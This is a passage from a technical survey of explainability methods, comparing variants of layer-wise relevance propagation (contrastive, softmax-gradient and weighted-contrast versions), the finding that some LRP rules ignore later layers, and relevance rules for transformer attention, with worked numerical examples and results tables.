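| Logit | (2, 1) | (7, 1) |
| Logit minus class mean | (0.67, 0.67) | (0.67, 0.67) |
| Logit minus probability-weighted mean | (0.07, 0.29) | (0.07, 0.29) |

Feature x₁ matters twice as much as x₂ for the raw logit. The two features matter equally after subtracting the class mean, and x₂ matters about four times as much as x₁ after subtracting the probability-weighted mean instead. Both corrections give the same attributions before and after the change to the model, so shift invariance alone is not a reason to choose one over the other.

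The difference between the corrections becomes clear from the gradient of the log-probability. Since log p₁ = z₁ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), its derivative is

∂ log p₁/∂xᵢ = ∂z₁/∂xᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ · ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ.

Multiplying by xᵢ gives the logit's contribution minus the mean contribution weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. If all the probabilities were one third, the same formula would subtract the ordinary class mean. The two corrections are therefore gradients of the same quantity, taken at the uniform prediction and at the actual one. In this example, the reference (0, 0) produces the uniform prediction, so the corrections describe the start and the end of the change. They sum to 1.33 and 0.36 respectively, but log p₁ rises by 0.75. The curvature of the softmax causes this mismatch.

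Pairwise comparisons explain the rankings more intuitively. The difference z₁ − z₂ equals x₂, so the contributions to "class 1 rather than class 2" are (0, 1). For "class 1 rather than class 3" they are (2, 1). Each correction is an average of these comparisons, including the trivial comparison of class 1 with itself. Class-mean subtraction gives every class a weight of one third. The probability-weighted version weights each class by its predicted probability at (1, 1), which is 0.260 for class 2 and only 0.035 for class 3. It gives x₁ little credit because x₁ helps class 1 only against class 3.

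The probability-weighted version therefore better shows what could still change this prediction. It is less suitable for explaining how the network reached the prediction from the reference, because x₁ did help to rule out class 3. Comparing two classes avoids the choice of weights, but the user must choose the second class. Because z₁ − z₂ = log(p₁/p₂), the contributions to this difference sum exactly to the change in the log ratio of the two probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues ranked pixels by such differences when they turned one handwritten digit into another, so a term shared by both classes could not have affected the ranking.

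### Contrastive LRP

LRP normally starts with the target class's logit and assigns zero to the other classes. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found that LRP's heatmaps hardly differed between classes. They applied the z⁺ rule above the first layer to three image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The heatmaps for an image's three most likely classes looked almost the same, and so did a heatmap for ten classes drawn at random from the hundred most likely. When a photograph contained a zebra and an elephant, the heatmap for either class highlighted both animals. The z⁺ rule's effect over many layers causes much of this problem, but Gu and colleagues tried to fix it at the output.

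Their contrastive LRP computes a heatmap R for the target class and another, R_dual, for an opposing concept such as "not a zebra". It then subtracts them and keeps only the positive part:

R_CLRP = max(0, R − R_dual).

Contrastive LRP can build the opposing concept in two ways. One spreads the target's logit z_t evenly over the other N − 1 classes. Because LRP's messages are proportional to the relevance they start from, this is equivalent to a single pass that starts with relevance z_t for the target and −z_t/(N − 1) for every other class. The other reverses the sign of the target's weights in the last layer, so that units that lowered the target's logit now receive the relevance. This works with the z⁺ rule, which separates positive from negative inputs. It would fail with the proportional rule, because reversing every sign leaves the proportions unchanged and the two heatmaps cancel completely.

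The starting relevances sum to zero, so if LRP conserves relevance, the attributions also sum to zero before clipping. Contrastive LRP therefore no longer divides the class score among the pixels, which was LRP's original aim. Its attributions rank pixels by how much more they support the target than the opposing concept. Clipping then removes all evidence against the target.

Gu and colleagues tested the heatmaps on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In one test, they found the pixel with the highest attribution, replaced the 9 × 9 patch around it with average values from the dataset, and recorded the drop in the correct class's activation.

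| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

The improvement over LRP is clear on AlexNet, an early and relatively shallow network, but small on the deeper VGG16. Guided Backpropagation did best on VGG16, although Gu and colleagues describe it as unable to distinguish classes. A method can evidently do well on this test by finding the most conspicuous object, which is usually the one named by the correct label, so the test provides little evidence about whether a heatmap depends on the class.

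Another test checked whether the strongest parts of each heatmap fell inside the box around the labeled object. Both contrastive versions beat ordinary LRP at every threshold. On VGG16, Guided Backpropagation was again more accurate when only the strongest pixels remained. More relevant to the original complaint, in pictures with several animals, contrastive LRP highlighted only the zebra for the class "zebra" and only the elephant for "elephant". Gu and colleagues acknowledge that contrastive LRP's heatmaps for similar classes are still similar.

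### Softmax-gradient LRP

Contrastive LRP penalizes every other class equally, however unlikely it is. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, argue that this can remove relevance from pixels that really support the target. In their version, the starting relevances are the derivatives of the target's probability p_t with respect to the logits:

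p_t(1 − p_t) for the target, and −p_t · p_n for every other class n.

These also sum to zero, but most of the penalty now falls on the classes that compete with the target. In the three-class example, contrastive LRP starts with 3, −1.5 and −1.5, while softmax-gradient LRP starts with 0.208, −0.183 and −0.025.

Iwana and colleagues repeated the patch test on VGG16 with patches from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9 pixels, this time measuring the drop in probability. For the correct class, their method caused larger drops than LRP and contrastive LRP at every patch size. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's heatmap by Guided Backpropagation's, did slightly better than their method for patches of 5 × 5 or more.

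They then used each method to explain the second most likely class, which avoids the bias toward the most conspicuous object. Softmax-gradient LRP did best at every patch size, and Guided Grad-CAM fell behind contrastive LRP. With ordinary LRP, covering the patch rated most relevant raised the second class's probability, as did covering a random patch. The top-rated patch presumably lay on the main object, so covering it weakened the leading class. This is the strongest evidence in either paper that the choice of starting relevances matters, because a method that ignores the class has no obvious way to succeed on this test.

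In the test with object boxes, softmax-gradient LRP beat the other two LRP methods, but Guided Grad-CAM was more accurate until the threshold included about 67% of the positive pixels. Softmax-gradient LRP worked poorly when the target filled the whole image and when it was a minor part of the scene. In one picture whose target was "chocolate sauce", the penalties for the other objects outweighed the sauce's relevance.

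Despite its name, softmax-gradient LRP does not compute the gradient of the probability multiplied by the input. LRP is designed to divide a score in proportion to the terms that make it up, so starting with a derivative instead distorts the result. In the three-class example, the proportional rule sends two thirds of class 1's 0.208 to x₁ and one third to x₂. All of class 2's −0.183 goes to x₁, while class 3's share is lost because class 3 has no connections to the features. The result is (−0.04, 0.07), which makes x₁ count against class 1. But increasing x₁ slightly would raise p₁, and gradient × input for p₁ is (0.05, 0.21).

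Multiplying each starting relevance by its logit fixes this. The starting values become 0.208 · 3 = 0.623, −0.183 · 2 = −0.366 and 0, and the proportional rule then gives exactly (0.05, 0.21). These are the earlier values (0.07, 0.29) multiplied by p₁ = 0.705.

Omitting the logit factor also destroys shift invariance. Adding 5x₁ to every logit changes the softmax-gradient LRP relevances from (−0.04, 0.07) to (−0.03, 0.03). It changes the contrastive LRP relevances, before clipping, from (0.5, 1) to (−1, 1), which reverses the sign of the first. Both methods consider all the classes, but they divide each logit's relevance in proportions that depend on the shared term. Multiplying by the logit cancels the denominator of those proportions. If the last layer uses the proportional rule, a shared term then cannot affect the relevances of the hidden units below it, whichever rules the lower layers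 use.

### Weighted contrasts and a replication

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, criticize softmax-gradient LRP for using the softmax gradient as a starting relevance without sufficient justification. They start from the target's ordinary attribution φ_t and subtract a weighted average of the attributions for its rivals:

φ_t − Σ α_s φ_s, summed over s ≠ t,  with α_s = p_s / (1 − p_t).

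The weights α_s are the probabilities the other classes would have if the target were removed. For gradient-based methods, the result equals the attribution for the probability p_t up to a positive factor, p_t(1 − p_t). In the three-class example it is (0.24, 1), which has the same proportions as (0.07, 0.29). A user can therefore compute it with one backward pass from the probability instead of one per class.

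They compared this weighted contrast with a mean contrast, which weights all the rivals equally, and a max contrast, which uses only the strongest rival. The mean contrast differs from DeepLIFT's class-mean subtraction only by a constant factor. In one experiment on nine standard ImageNet classifiers, they nudged images in the direction each attribution gave. The plain logit gradient mostly raised the logit, while the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy most. Calculus nearly guarantees this result, since moving along the gradient of a quantity raises that quantity. The experiment shows that raising the logit often doesn't raise the probability, but it doesn't show that one explanation is more accurate than the other.

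A test on photographs of 200 kinds of birds is more informative. The researchers chose images for which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the regions with positive attribution for that class, or only those with negative attribution, and blurred the rest. They measured the second class's share of the combined probability of the top two. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the test with their own code and their own trained network in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. The table gives their results for activation × gradient at the last convolutional layer. In a ReLU network, this method is equivalent to stopping ε-LRP at that layer.

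| Second class's share | Wang and Wang | Eriksson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.290 | 0.288 |
| Positive regions kept, logit | 0.450 | 0.560 |
| Positive regions kept, weighted contrast | 0.749 | 0.738 |
| Negative regions kept, logit | 0.417 | 0.390 |
| Negative regions kept, weighted contrast | 0.178 | 0.211 |

Keeping only the regions that count against the second class should lower its share. With the logit attribution, the share rose instead. Blurring may explain part of this rise, because it makes two similar birds harder to tell apart, which moves the share toward one half. The weighted contrast moved the share in the right direction in both studies. The measure compares two classes, so it favors a contrastive explanation, but this is legitimate when a user wants to know why the network chose one bird over another.

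The replication was less successful with the heatmaps. Eriksson and colleagues found much larger negative areas than the original paper shows, and could not determine why because the paper does not describe how the heatmaps were made. They learned from the original researchers that the nudging experiment had allowed changes three times as large as the paper stated. With that correction, they confirmed the experiment's main pattern.

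In both studies, the mean contrast looked almost identical to the plain logit attribution. Wang and Wang explain that the other classes' positive and negative attributions cancel, and that dividing by 199 leaves little to subtract. Ordinary training also contributes. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit c is p_c minus 1 for the correct class and p_c for any other, so these derivatives sum to zero, and plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the classes' weights in the last layer. That sum keeps its small random starting value, or shrinks if training penalizes large weights.

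The last layer of an ordinary classifier is thus unlikely to contain large shared terms like the one in the altered VGG19. The target still overlaps with the few classes it is most easily confused with, but an unweighted mean over 200 classes barely reflects that overlap. DeepLIFT's correction therefore protects against a manipulated model but does little to separate two similar bird classes.

### Confident predictions

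Explaining the probability brings back the problem of vanishing gradients. Let w be the weighted contrast computed from gradients. Three natural scores for a class then have gradients that differ only by a factor:

∇p_t = p_t(1 − p_t) · w,  ∇ log p_t = (1 − p_t) · w,  ∇ log(p_t / (1 − p_t)) = w.

As p_t approaches 1, the gradients of the probability and the log-probability shrink toward zero even if w does not. The gradient of the log-odds, log(p_t / (1 − p_t)), lacks the factor that causes this. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses the same fact to trace a language model's answers to its training documents. There, the log-odds can preserve a signal from confidently predicted words that the usual loss suppresses. For a single sigmoid output, the log-odds are the logit, so this choice agrees with DeepLIFT's advice in the case where that advice is least controversial.

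At any one input, the three gradients differ only by a positive factor, so they rank the features identically. Methods that combine gradients from several inputs can rank features differently depending on the score, because p_t varies between inputs and each score weights those inputs differently. An example in Lerma and Lucas (2023), *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, fits this explanation. Switching from the probability to the log-probability barely changed Grad-CAM's heatmap, but visibly changed the heatmap of a variant that adds up gradients along a path. Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities for path methods, which also pass through less confident predictions, and accept logits for methods like Grad-CAM that use only the gradient at the input.

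The choice of score also has large effects in language models. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranked the words of a prompt by their attributions for the same generated word. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.57 between the logit and the log-probability, 0.62 between the logit and the probability, and 0.47 between the log-probability and the probability. The paper attributes the last difference to rescaling by the generated word's probability, but rescaling at a single input would not change the order, so the correlation would be 1. Something else in the procedure must lower it, perhaps an average of gradients over several inputs.

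Comparing two probabilities by subtraction can also fail when the model is confident. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025), a study of speech-to-text models, examines a common score that subtracts the change in a rival word's probability from the change in the chosen word's. If the chosen word has a probability of 0.98 and the rival 0.001, removing part of the input usually changes the chosen word's probability far more than the rival's, so the contrast looks almost the same as an explanation of the chosen word alone. Using a ratio of probabilities avoids this, because a rival's rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as a tenfold increase.

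The logarithm of such a ratio is the difference between two logits, which LRP can use directly as its starting score. To study errors in language models, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) starts a version of LRP for transformers from the logit of the wrong word minus that of a plausible alternative. The attributions then estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the wrong word scoring higher than the alternative.

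## Do attributions depend on the later layers?

A contrastive starting score helps only if the backward pass preserves the contrast down to the input. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that several LRP rules lose it, producing nearly the same heatmap whatever relevance they start from. The network's last layers, which decide between the classes, therefore have almost no effect on the explanation.

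### Changing the class or the weights

One way to check for this problem is to explain a different class and see whether the heatmap changes. Another, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, is to replace the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down. This ruins the classifier, so an explanation of it should change too. Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation fails this test.

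Sixt and colleagues ran both tests on 200 ImageNet images with VGG-16 and with ResNet-50, a deeper network with skip connections. They compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. When they explained a random class instead of the correct one, one group of methods, which included LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The methods fell into the same two groups when the researchers randomized the weights, and the first group's heatmaps stayed similar even when they randomized convolutional layers. For a picture of a cat and a dog, VGG-16's heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

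### Why the starting relevance fades

For a given image, the z⁺ rule (α = 1, β = 0) multiplies a layer's relevances by a matrix Z. Column j of Z contains the shares that neuron j sends to the neurons below it. The shares are never negative, and without biases each column sums to 1.

Suppose that a network has three layers with two neurons each and that all three layers have the same matrix. Going back through one, two and three layers then gives

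```
Z  = | 0.7  0.4 |    Z² = | 0.61  0.52 |    Z³ = | 0.583  0.556 |
     | 0.3  0.6 |         | 0.39  0.48 |         | 0.417  0.444 |
```

The first column is the attribution for class 1 and the second is the attribution for class 2, each with a starting relevance of 1. After one layer, a different neuron has the larger attribution for each class. After three, the first feature has a little over half the relevance for both classes, and the gap between the classes has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.027. The cosine similarity of the columns, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, rises from 0.84 to 0.98 and then 0.999.

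With the same matrices, randomizing the top layer has a limited effect on the attributions. The product of the two lower layers' matrices has columns (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48). Under the z⁺ rule, any top layer produces a weighted average of these columns, so the first feature receives between 52% and 61% of the relevance whatever the top weights are.

A matrix has rank one if all its columns are multiples of a single column. Multiplying such a matrix by any starting relevance gives a multiple of that column, so the starting relevance affects only the result's size and sign. Software usually rescales heatmaps for display, which removes the difference in size. Randomizing the last layer sometimes flipped the sign, so Sixt and colleagues also compared each heatmap with an inverted copy and kept the higher score.

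They proved that products of non-negative matrices approach rank one as the number of layers grows, provided that the matrices themselves settle toward a limit. The argument has four steps:

1. The columns of the first matrix have no negative entries, so they lie in a cone within the positive quadrant.
2. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces each column with a positively weighted sum of the old ones. The new columns lie inside the old cone, so the widest angle between any two of them cannot grow.
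3. The cosine of this angle therefore never falls. Since it cannot exceed 1, it must approach a limit.
4. If the limit were below 1, further multiplications would keep raising the cosine by at least some fixed percentage, and it would eventually pass 1. The limit must therefore be 1, which means that all columns end up pointing the same way.

The last step fails if the limiting matrix has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. For example, if every neuron passes all its relevance to a different neuron below, the relevance never mixes, so it doesn't converge. This exception partly applies to convolutions. A 1 × 1 convolution mixes the channels at each image position but not the positions themselves, so relevance converges separately at each position. Larger kernels overlap, so they also mix positions, but more slowly than a fully connected layer does.

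The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, but VGG-16 has sixteen. To see how fast the columns converge, Sixt and colleagues multiplied random non-negative matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. After seven multiplications, the product's columns were identical up to rounding error. The simulation treated every convolution as 1 × 1, so it shows how fast they converge at a single position, not across a whole image.

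### Convergence rule by rule

Randomizing weights changes both the network and the explanation. To study the backward pass alone, Sixt and colleagues kept the trained weights and replaced the relevance at a late layer with random numbers. They sent two lists of these numbers back through the network and computed the cosine similarity of the results at each layer, in 1,000 total runs over the 200 images.

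On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the median similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly every method tested. The clear exceptions were DeepLIFT and LRP's proportional rule. Even in a CIFAR10 network with only four convolutional and two fully connected layers, the median for α = 1 and β = 0 was above 0.999999, so high similarity does not require a very deep network.

| LRP rule | Can it send negative shares? | Result |
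|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Yes | Does not converge |
| z⁺ (α = 1, β = 0) | No | Converges, as the theorem predicts |
| Deep Taylor rules (z⁺, w², zᴮ) | No | Converge, as the theorem predicts |
| α = 2, β = −1 | Yes | Converges in the experiments |
| α = 5, β = −4 | Yes | Converges considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 |
| Proportional in fully connected layers, αβ in convolutional layers | Only in some layers if α = 1 | Converges once the backward pass reaches the convolutional layers |

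The proportional rule avoids this because, in a ReLU network, it is the same as gradient × input, whose matrices contain negative entries. Suppose one neuron has inputs 3 and −1, and another has −1 and 3. The proportional rule gives the inputs shares of (1.5, −0.5) for the first neuron and (−0.5, 1.5) for the second. After three such layers, the shares are (4.5, −3.5) and (−3.5, 4.5). The classes still get different attributions, but these are large numbers that nearly cancel, which helps explain why the proportional rule produces noisy maps in deep networks.

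Negative shares do not always prevent convergence, as the result for α = 2 shows. In simulations, chains of random matrices still converged when the weight on their negative parts was below about 4. Larger values of α weaken the convergence but make the maps noisier. The αβ rule therefore seems to involve a trade-off between clean heatmaps and ones that depend on the class.

The last row of the table matters most in practice, because Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommend that combination for image classifiers. On VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, randomizing the weights mostly made whole regions of these heatmaps stronger or weaker and left the details within each region unchanged. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the combination did not prevent convergence across the image. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 work on a grid of 7 × 7 positions, where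 a few 3 × 3 kernels are enough to mix the whole image. Contrastive LRP does not prevent convergence either, because it subtracts two nearly identical maps and so only makes their small difference visible.

### Why DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT with RevealCancel avoids the same problem, even though it keeps separate totals for positive and negative contributions, because the two totals influence each other at every layer. A contribution changes sign when it passes backward through a negative weight, so it moves from one total to the other.

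To confirm that this exchange prevents DeepLIFT from converging, Sixt and colleagues removed it by passing positive contributions only through positive weights and negative contributions only through negative weights. This leaves two independent chains of matrices. The matrices in the positive chain are non-negative, and so is the product of any two matrices in the negative chain. As the theorem predicts, the altered version converged, and it was among the fastest methods to do so. This is good evidence for the explanation because only one part of the method was changed.

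The Rescale rule has no separate totals to exchange, but it keeps the sign of every weight and multiplies by the average slope of each ReLU. Its matrices can therefore have negative entries, so the theorem does not apply.

### How much it matters

Sixt and colleagues point out that most pictures in the standard datasets contain one kind of object, so a heatmap that just highlights that object will look right. This may be why few people noticed that many LRP heatmaps seem to barely depend on the class. The problem may be harmless in some applications. When a network detects signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, for instance, local low-level features may be the only evidence, with nothing in the image favoring a competing diagnosis.

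The result is about what the rules compute, so it is also separate from Sixt and Landgraf's later objection to deep Taylor decomposition, which is about how the rules' inventors justified them.

### The reply from LRP's developers

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), several of LRP's inventors responded to the use of randomization tests. They first compared attribution methods on three ImageNet classifiers and 1,000 images by blurring the 30 patches with the highest attributions and measuring how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants did much better than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. Yet the randomization test favors the gradient-based methods.

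Part of their explanation is that SSIM rewards noise. For two heatmaps A and B, one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within a patch, σ_AB is the covariance and C is a small constant. If both heatmaps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the SSIM. A method that ignored the network and drew random pixels would therefore pass the test with an excellent score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of their success may be unearned.

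A network with random upper layers also still has much in common with the original. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, no upper layer can make that patch relevant, and skip connections carry information past the randomized weights. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolution in the last block of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were strongly correlated, and the LRP heatmap hardly changed. This is arguably the correct result, because the network's output had not changed much either.

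Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a layer has two equal-sized groups of channels, every channel in one group is at least three times as active as any in the other, and the next layer's weights are random. According to a theorem in the paper, when the strong group's contribution to a neuron is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it with a probability of at most about 10%. Heatmaps should therefore keep highlighting the same regions to some extent.

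These arguments show that a lower SSIM does not mean a better explanation, so it is not a sound basis for ranking methods. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization has any effect. Most of the 2020 criticism still holds, however. Noise can make an SSIM too low, but it cannot push one close to 1, and the cosine measurements neither use SSIM nor randomize any weights. Shared lower layers explain why heatmaps for two classes would overlap, but not why the heatmap for "zebra" would also highlight an elephant.

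The patch experiment is not conclusive either, because ordinary LRP failed a similar test when Iwana and colleagues applied it to the second most likely class. The reply is more convincing as a defense of mixed rules. Its VGG-16 example uses the proportional rule in the fully connected layers and the γ rule in most convolutional layers, with γ falling from 1 to 0.01. Those heatmaps do change, though they keep their main outlines.

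*Playing the network backward* (2026) follows the advice about SSIM. Citing Binder and colleagues, it leaves SSIM out of its randomization test and instead compares the ranking of pixels and the direction of local edges. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports all three measures for SplitLRP, a variant of LRP for networks rewritten as a difference of two convex functions. Randomizing VGG16's last three layers gave a rank correlation of about 1.00 and an edge similarity of about 0.99, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. Someone who looked only at SSIM would have concluded that the heatmaps had changed a lot, although the order of the pixels was almost the same. SplitLRP evidently still has the insensitivity to later layers that Sixt and colleagues described.

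### Bounded values and a tuned γ rule

A more recent paper treats LRP's weak dependence on the weights partly as an advantage. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2026), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, also write LRP as a product of matrices, but ask how large the attributions can become. If the starting relevance is 1 and α = 1, every attribution lies between 0 and 1, however large the weights are. For α above 1 and a network with n layers, the attributions lie in a range of width

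(2α − 1) · (2α)ⁿ⁻¹.

This bound does not depend on the weights either, but for α = 2 and sixteen layers it is about 3.2 billion, so only the bound for α = 1 is informative in a deep network. The corresponding bound for the gradient is the product of the sizes of the weights in all the layers.

Some users average heatmaps over many slightly altered copies of an image, and bounded attributions should make these averages more stable. To test this, the researchers computed two such averages from separate sets of copies and measured the distance between them. On ResNet-50 with added noise, the distance was more than 400 times as large for the squared gradient as for LRP with α = 1. Most of this difference came from the methods' different scales. According to the paper's supplement, the ratio fell to between 1.1 and 1.2 once all heatmaps had the same overall size. For gradient × input, the ratio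 to LRP was still 5.5 to 8.2.

None of this answers the 2020 criticism. The bound for α = 1 holds because the shares are non-negative and sum to 1, which is also the property that causes convergence to rank one. A rule that gave every class an identical heatmap would also satisfy the bound. An earlier version of the paper explicitly declines to argue that one attribution method is generally better than another.

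The work on the γ rule is of more practical use. This rule counts positive inputs 1 + γ times and negative inputs once:

Mᵢⱼ = (uᵢⱼ + γuᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ (uₖⱼ + γuₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ.

The γ rule is the same as the proportional rule when γ = 0, and it approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows. Let P be the sum of a neuron's positive inputs and N the absolute value of the sum of its negative inputs. The rule's denominator is (1 + γ)P − N, which can come close to zero. For example, with γ = 10, P = 1 and N = 10.9, the denominator is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 110 and −109. This can happen when a positive bias keeps a ReLU unit active, or with the smoother nonlinearities of many recent networks, whose output is nonzero for some negative sums. It cannot happen in an active ReLU unit without a bias, because P is then larger than N.

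The "lifted" γ rule prevents this by raising γ to at least (N/P)² wherever the user's value is lower. In the example, γ becomes 118.8 and the messages become 1.10 and −0.10. On Swin-V2-Tiny, an image transformer, a fixed γ of 5 gave a faithfulness score below zero. Lifting it raised the score to 0.04, slightly above the 0.03 from a fixed γ of 100. On the convolutional network EfficientNet-V2-S, lifting raised the score from 0.003 to 0.01. These improvements are statistically clear but small, and they mainly show that users don't need to search for a safe value of γ when they use the lifted rule.

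Lifting also moves the rule toward z⁺, and the shift is largest at neurons with strong negative inputs. Sixt and colleagues concluded that negative relevance is crucial for avoiding convergence, so lifting could make the attributions less sensitive to the class even as it stabilizes them. Comparing the lifted rule's heatmaps for two classes would detect this, whereas faithfulness scores for a single class cannot.

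## Relevance propagation in transformers

The LRP rules described so far, including the lifted γ rule, all divide relevance within a weighted sum whose weights stay fixed after training. Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, also compute new weights, called attention weights, for every input. LRP needs further rules for these, and researchers disagree about whether attention weights should receive any relevance.

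### Where conservation fails

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or patches of an image, and represents each token as a list of numbers. An attention head then computes an output for each position j as a weighted average over the tokens i:

O_j = Σᵢ A_ji V_i,  A_ji = exp(Z_ji) / Σₖ exp(Z_jk),  Z_ji = Q_j · K_i / √d.

The query Q_j, key K_i and value V_i are linear functions of the tokens, and d is the length of a key. The score Z_ji measures how well a query matches a key, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights A_ji that sum to 1. The tokens therefore affect the output through both the values and the weights that multiply them.

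Suppose a head attends to two tokens with values 4 and 0 and scores 2.10 and 1. The attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 0.75 · 4 = 3. Gradient × input assigns 3 to the values and another 0.82 each to the query and the keys, about 4.65 in total. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) traces the excess over 3 to the covariance between the scores and the tokens, which is rarely zero because the scores depend on the tokens.

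Transformers also contain normalization layers, which cause the opposite problem. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + δ),

where δ is a tiny constant. Doubling every input hardly changes the output, so the derivative in that direction is almost zero. Gradient × input therefore passes on only a fraction δ / (Var(x) + δ) of the total relevance. With a variance of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is about one millionth. Individual inputs can still receive large attributions, but these almost cancel.

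### Holding the attention weights fixed

Ali and colleagues proposed conservative propagation, or CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. The head then becomes an ordinary weighted sum of values, and the proportional rule applies to each component p of the output:

R(V_ip) = Σⱼ (A_ji V_ip / O_jp) · R(O_jp).

CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so the queries and keys receive no relevance. It also treats the standard deviation in LayerNorm as a constant, which leaves only linear operations in that layer. A programmer can implement both rules by blocking the gradient through the attention weights and the standard deviation, then computing gradient × input.

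To test the rules, Ali and colleagues started with texts made entirely of "unknown" tokens and restored the original words in order of relevance, measuring the average probability of the correct class as they did so. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, gradient × input scored 0.847. The attention rule alone raised this to 0.855, the LayerNorm rule alone to 0.907, and both together to 0.908. On the longer IMDB reviews, the attention rule alone lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911, while both rules together raised it to 0.939. Most of the improvement came from the LayerNorm rule, and these results provide little evidence about whether attention weights should receive relevance.

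Holding the attention weights fixed also hides competition between tokens. In the two-token example, CP-LRP assigns all 3 units of relevance to the first token's value and none to the second token, whose value is zero. But removing the second token would give the first all the attention and raise the output from 3 to 4, so the second token's presence lowers the output by 1.

### Splitting the product

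Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore pass relevance through the attention weights too. Their product rule gives each factor an equal share. For the weights and values of an attention head, this means

R(A_ji) = Σₚ (A_ji V_ip / 2O_jp) · R(O_jp),  R(V_ip) = Σⱼ (A_ji V_ip / 2O_jp) · R(O_jp),

with a small stabilizer in the denominator. The relevance of the weights then goes back through the softmax, using a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual scores:

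R(Z_ji) = Z_ji · (R(A_ji) − A_ji · Σₖ R(A_jk)).

The product rule again divides each score's relevance between the query and the key. AttnLRP passes relevance through normalization layers unchanged, much as CP-LRP does.

DeepLIFT already had a rule for products in 2016. For y = a · v, Shrikumar and colleagues used the multipliers

m(a, y) = v⁰ + ½Δv,  m(v, y) = a⁰ + ½Δa,

where a⁰ and v⁰ are the reference values. Each contribution is that factor's Shapley value. This rule would also restore completeness in the product example of Ancona and colleagues.

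The table compares the rules on the product 0.75 · 4 = 3 from the two-token example. The reference for the value is always zero.

| Rule | Attention weight | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| CP-LRP | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT, reference weight 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT, reference weight 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT, reference weight 0.75 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

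AttnLRP thus corresponds to a reference of zero for the attention weight, and CP-LRP to a reference equal to the weight's actual value. Neither is an obvious choice. Attention weights sum to 1, so they can't all be zero, and a head that ignored its input would give each of the two tokens a weight of 0.5.

Achtibat and colleagues use a similar fact to justify their softmax rule. When all N scores are zero, softmax outputs 1/N for each, so they argue that its linear approximation should include a bias that absorbs relevance. In the example, the attention weights receive 1.5 units of relevance. The rule passes 0.79 to the first score and −0.375 to the second, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1.09. The negative share correctly shows that the second token competes with the first. If the scores were 1.10 and 0, the attention weights would be the same, but the second score would receive no relevance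 because the rule multiplies by the score.

### What AttnLRP's tests compared

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on an image transformer (ViT-B/16) and three language models, using two measures on which higher scores are better. For the image model and LLaMa 2, they replaced patches or tokens in order of relevance and measured the gap between starting with the least relevant and starting with the most relevant. For Mixtral and Flan-T5, they used questions from SQuAD v2, whose answers appear in an accompanying text, and counted how often the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer.

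| Model and data | Gradient × input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.80 | 2.53 | 6.19 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, IMDB reviews | 0.12 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | 0.18 | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD v2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

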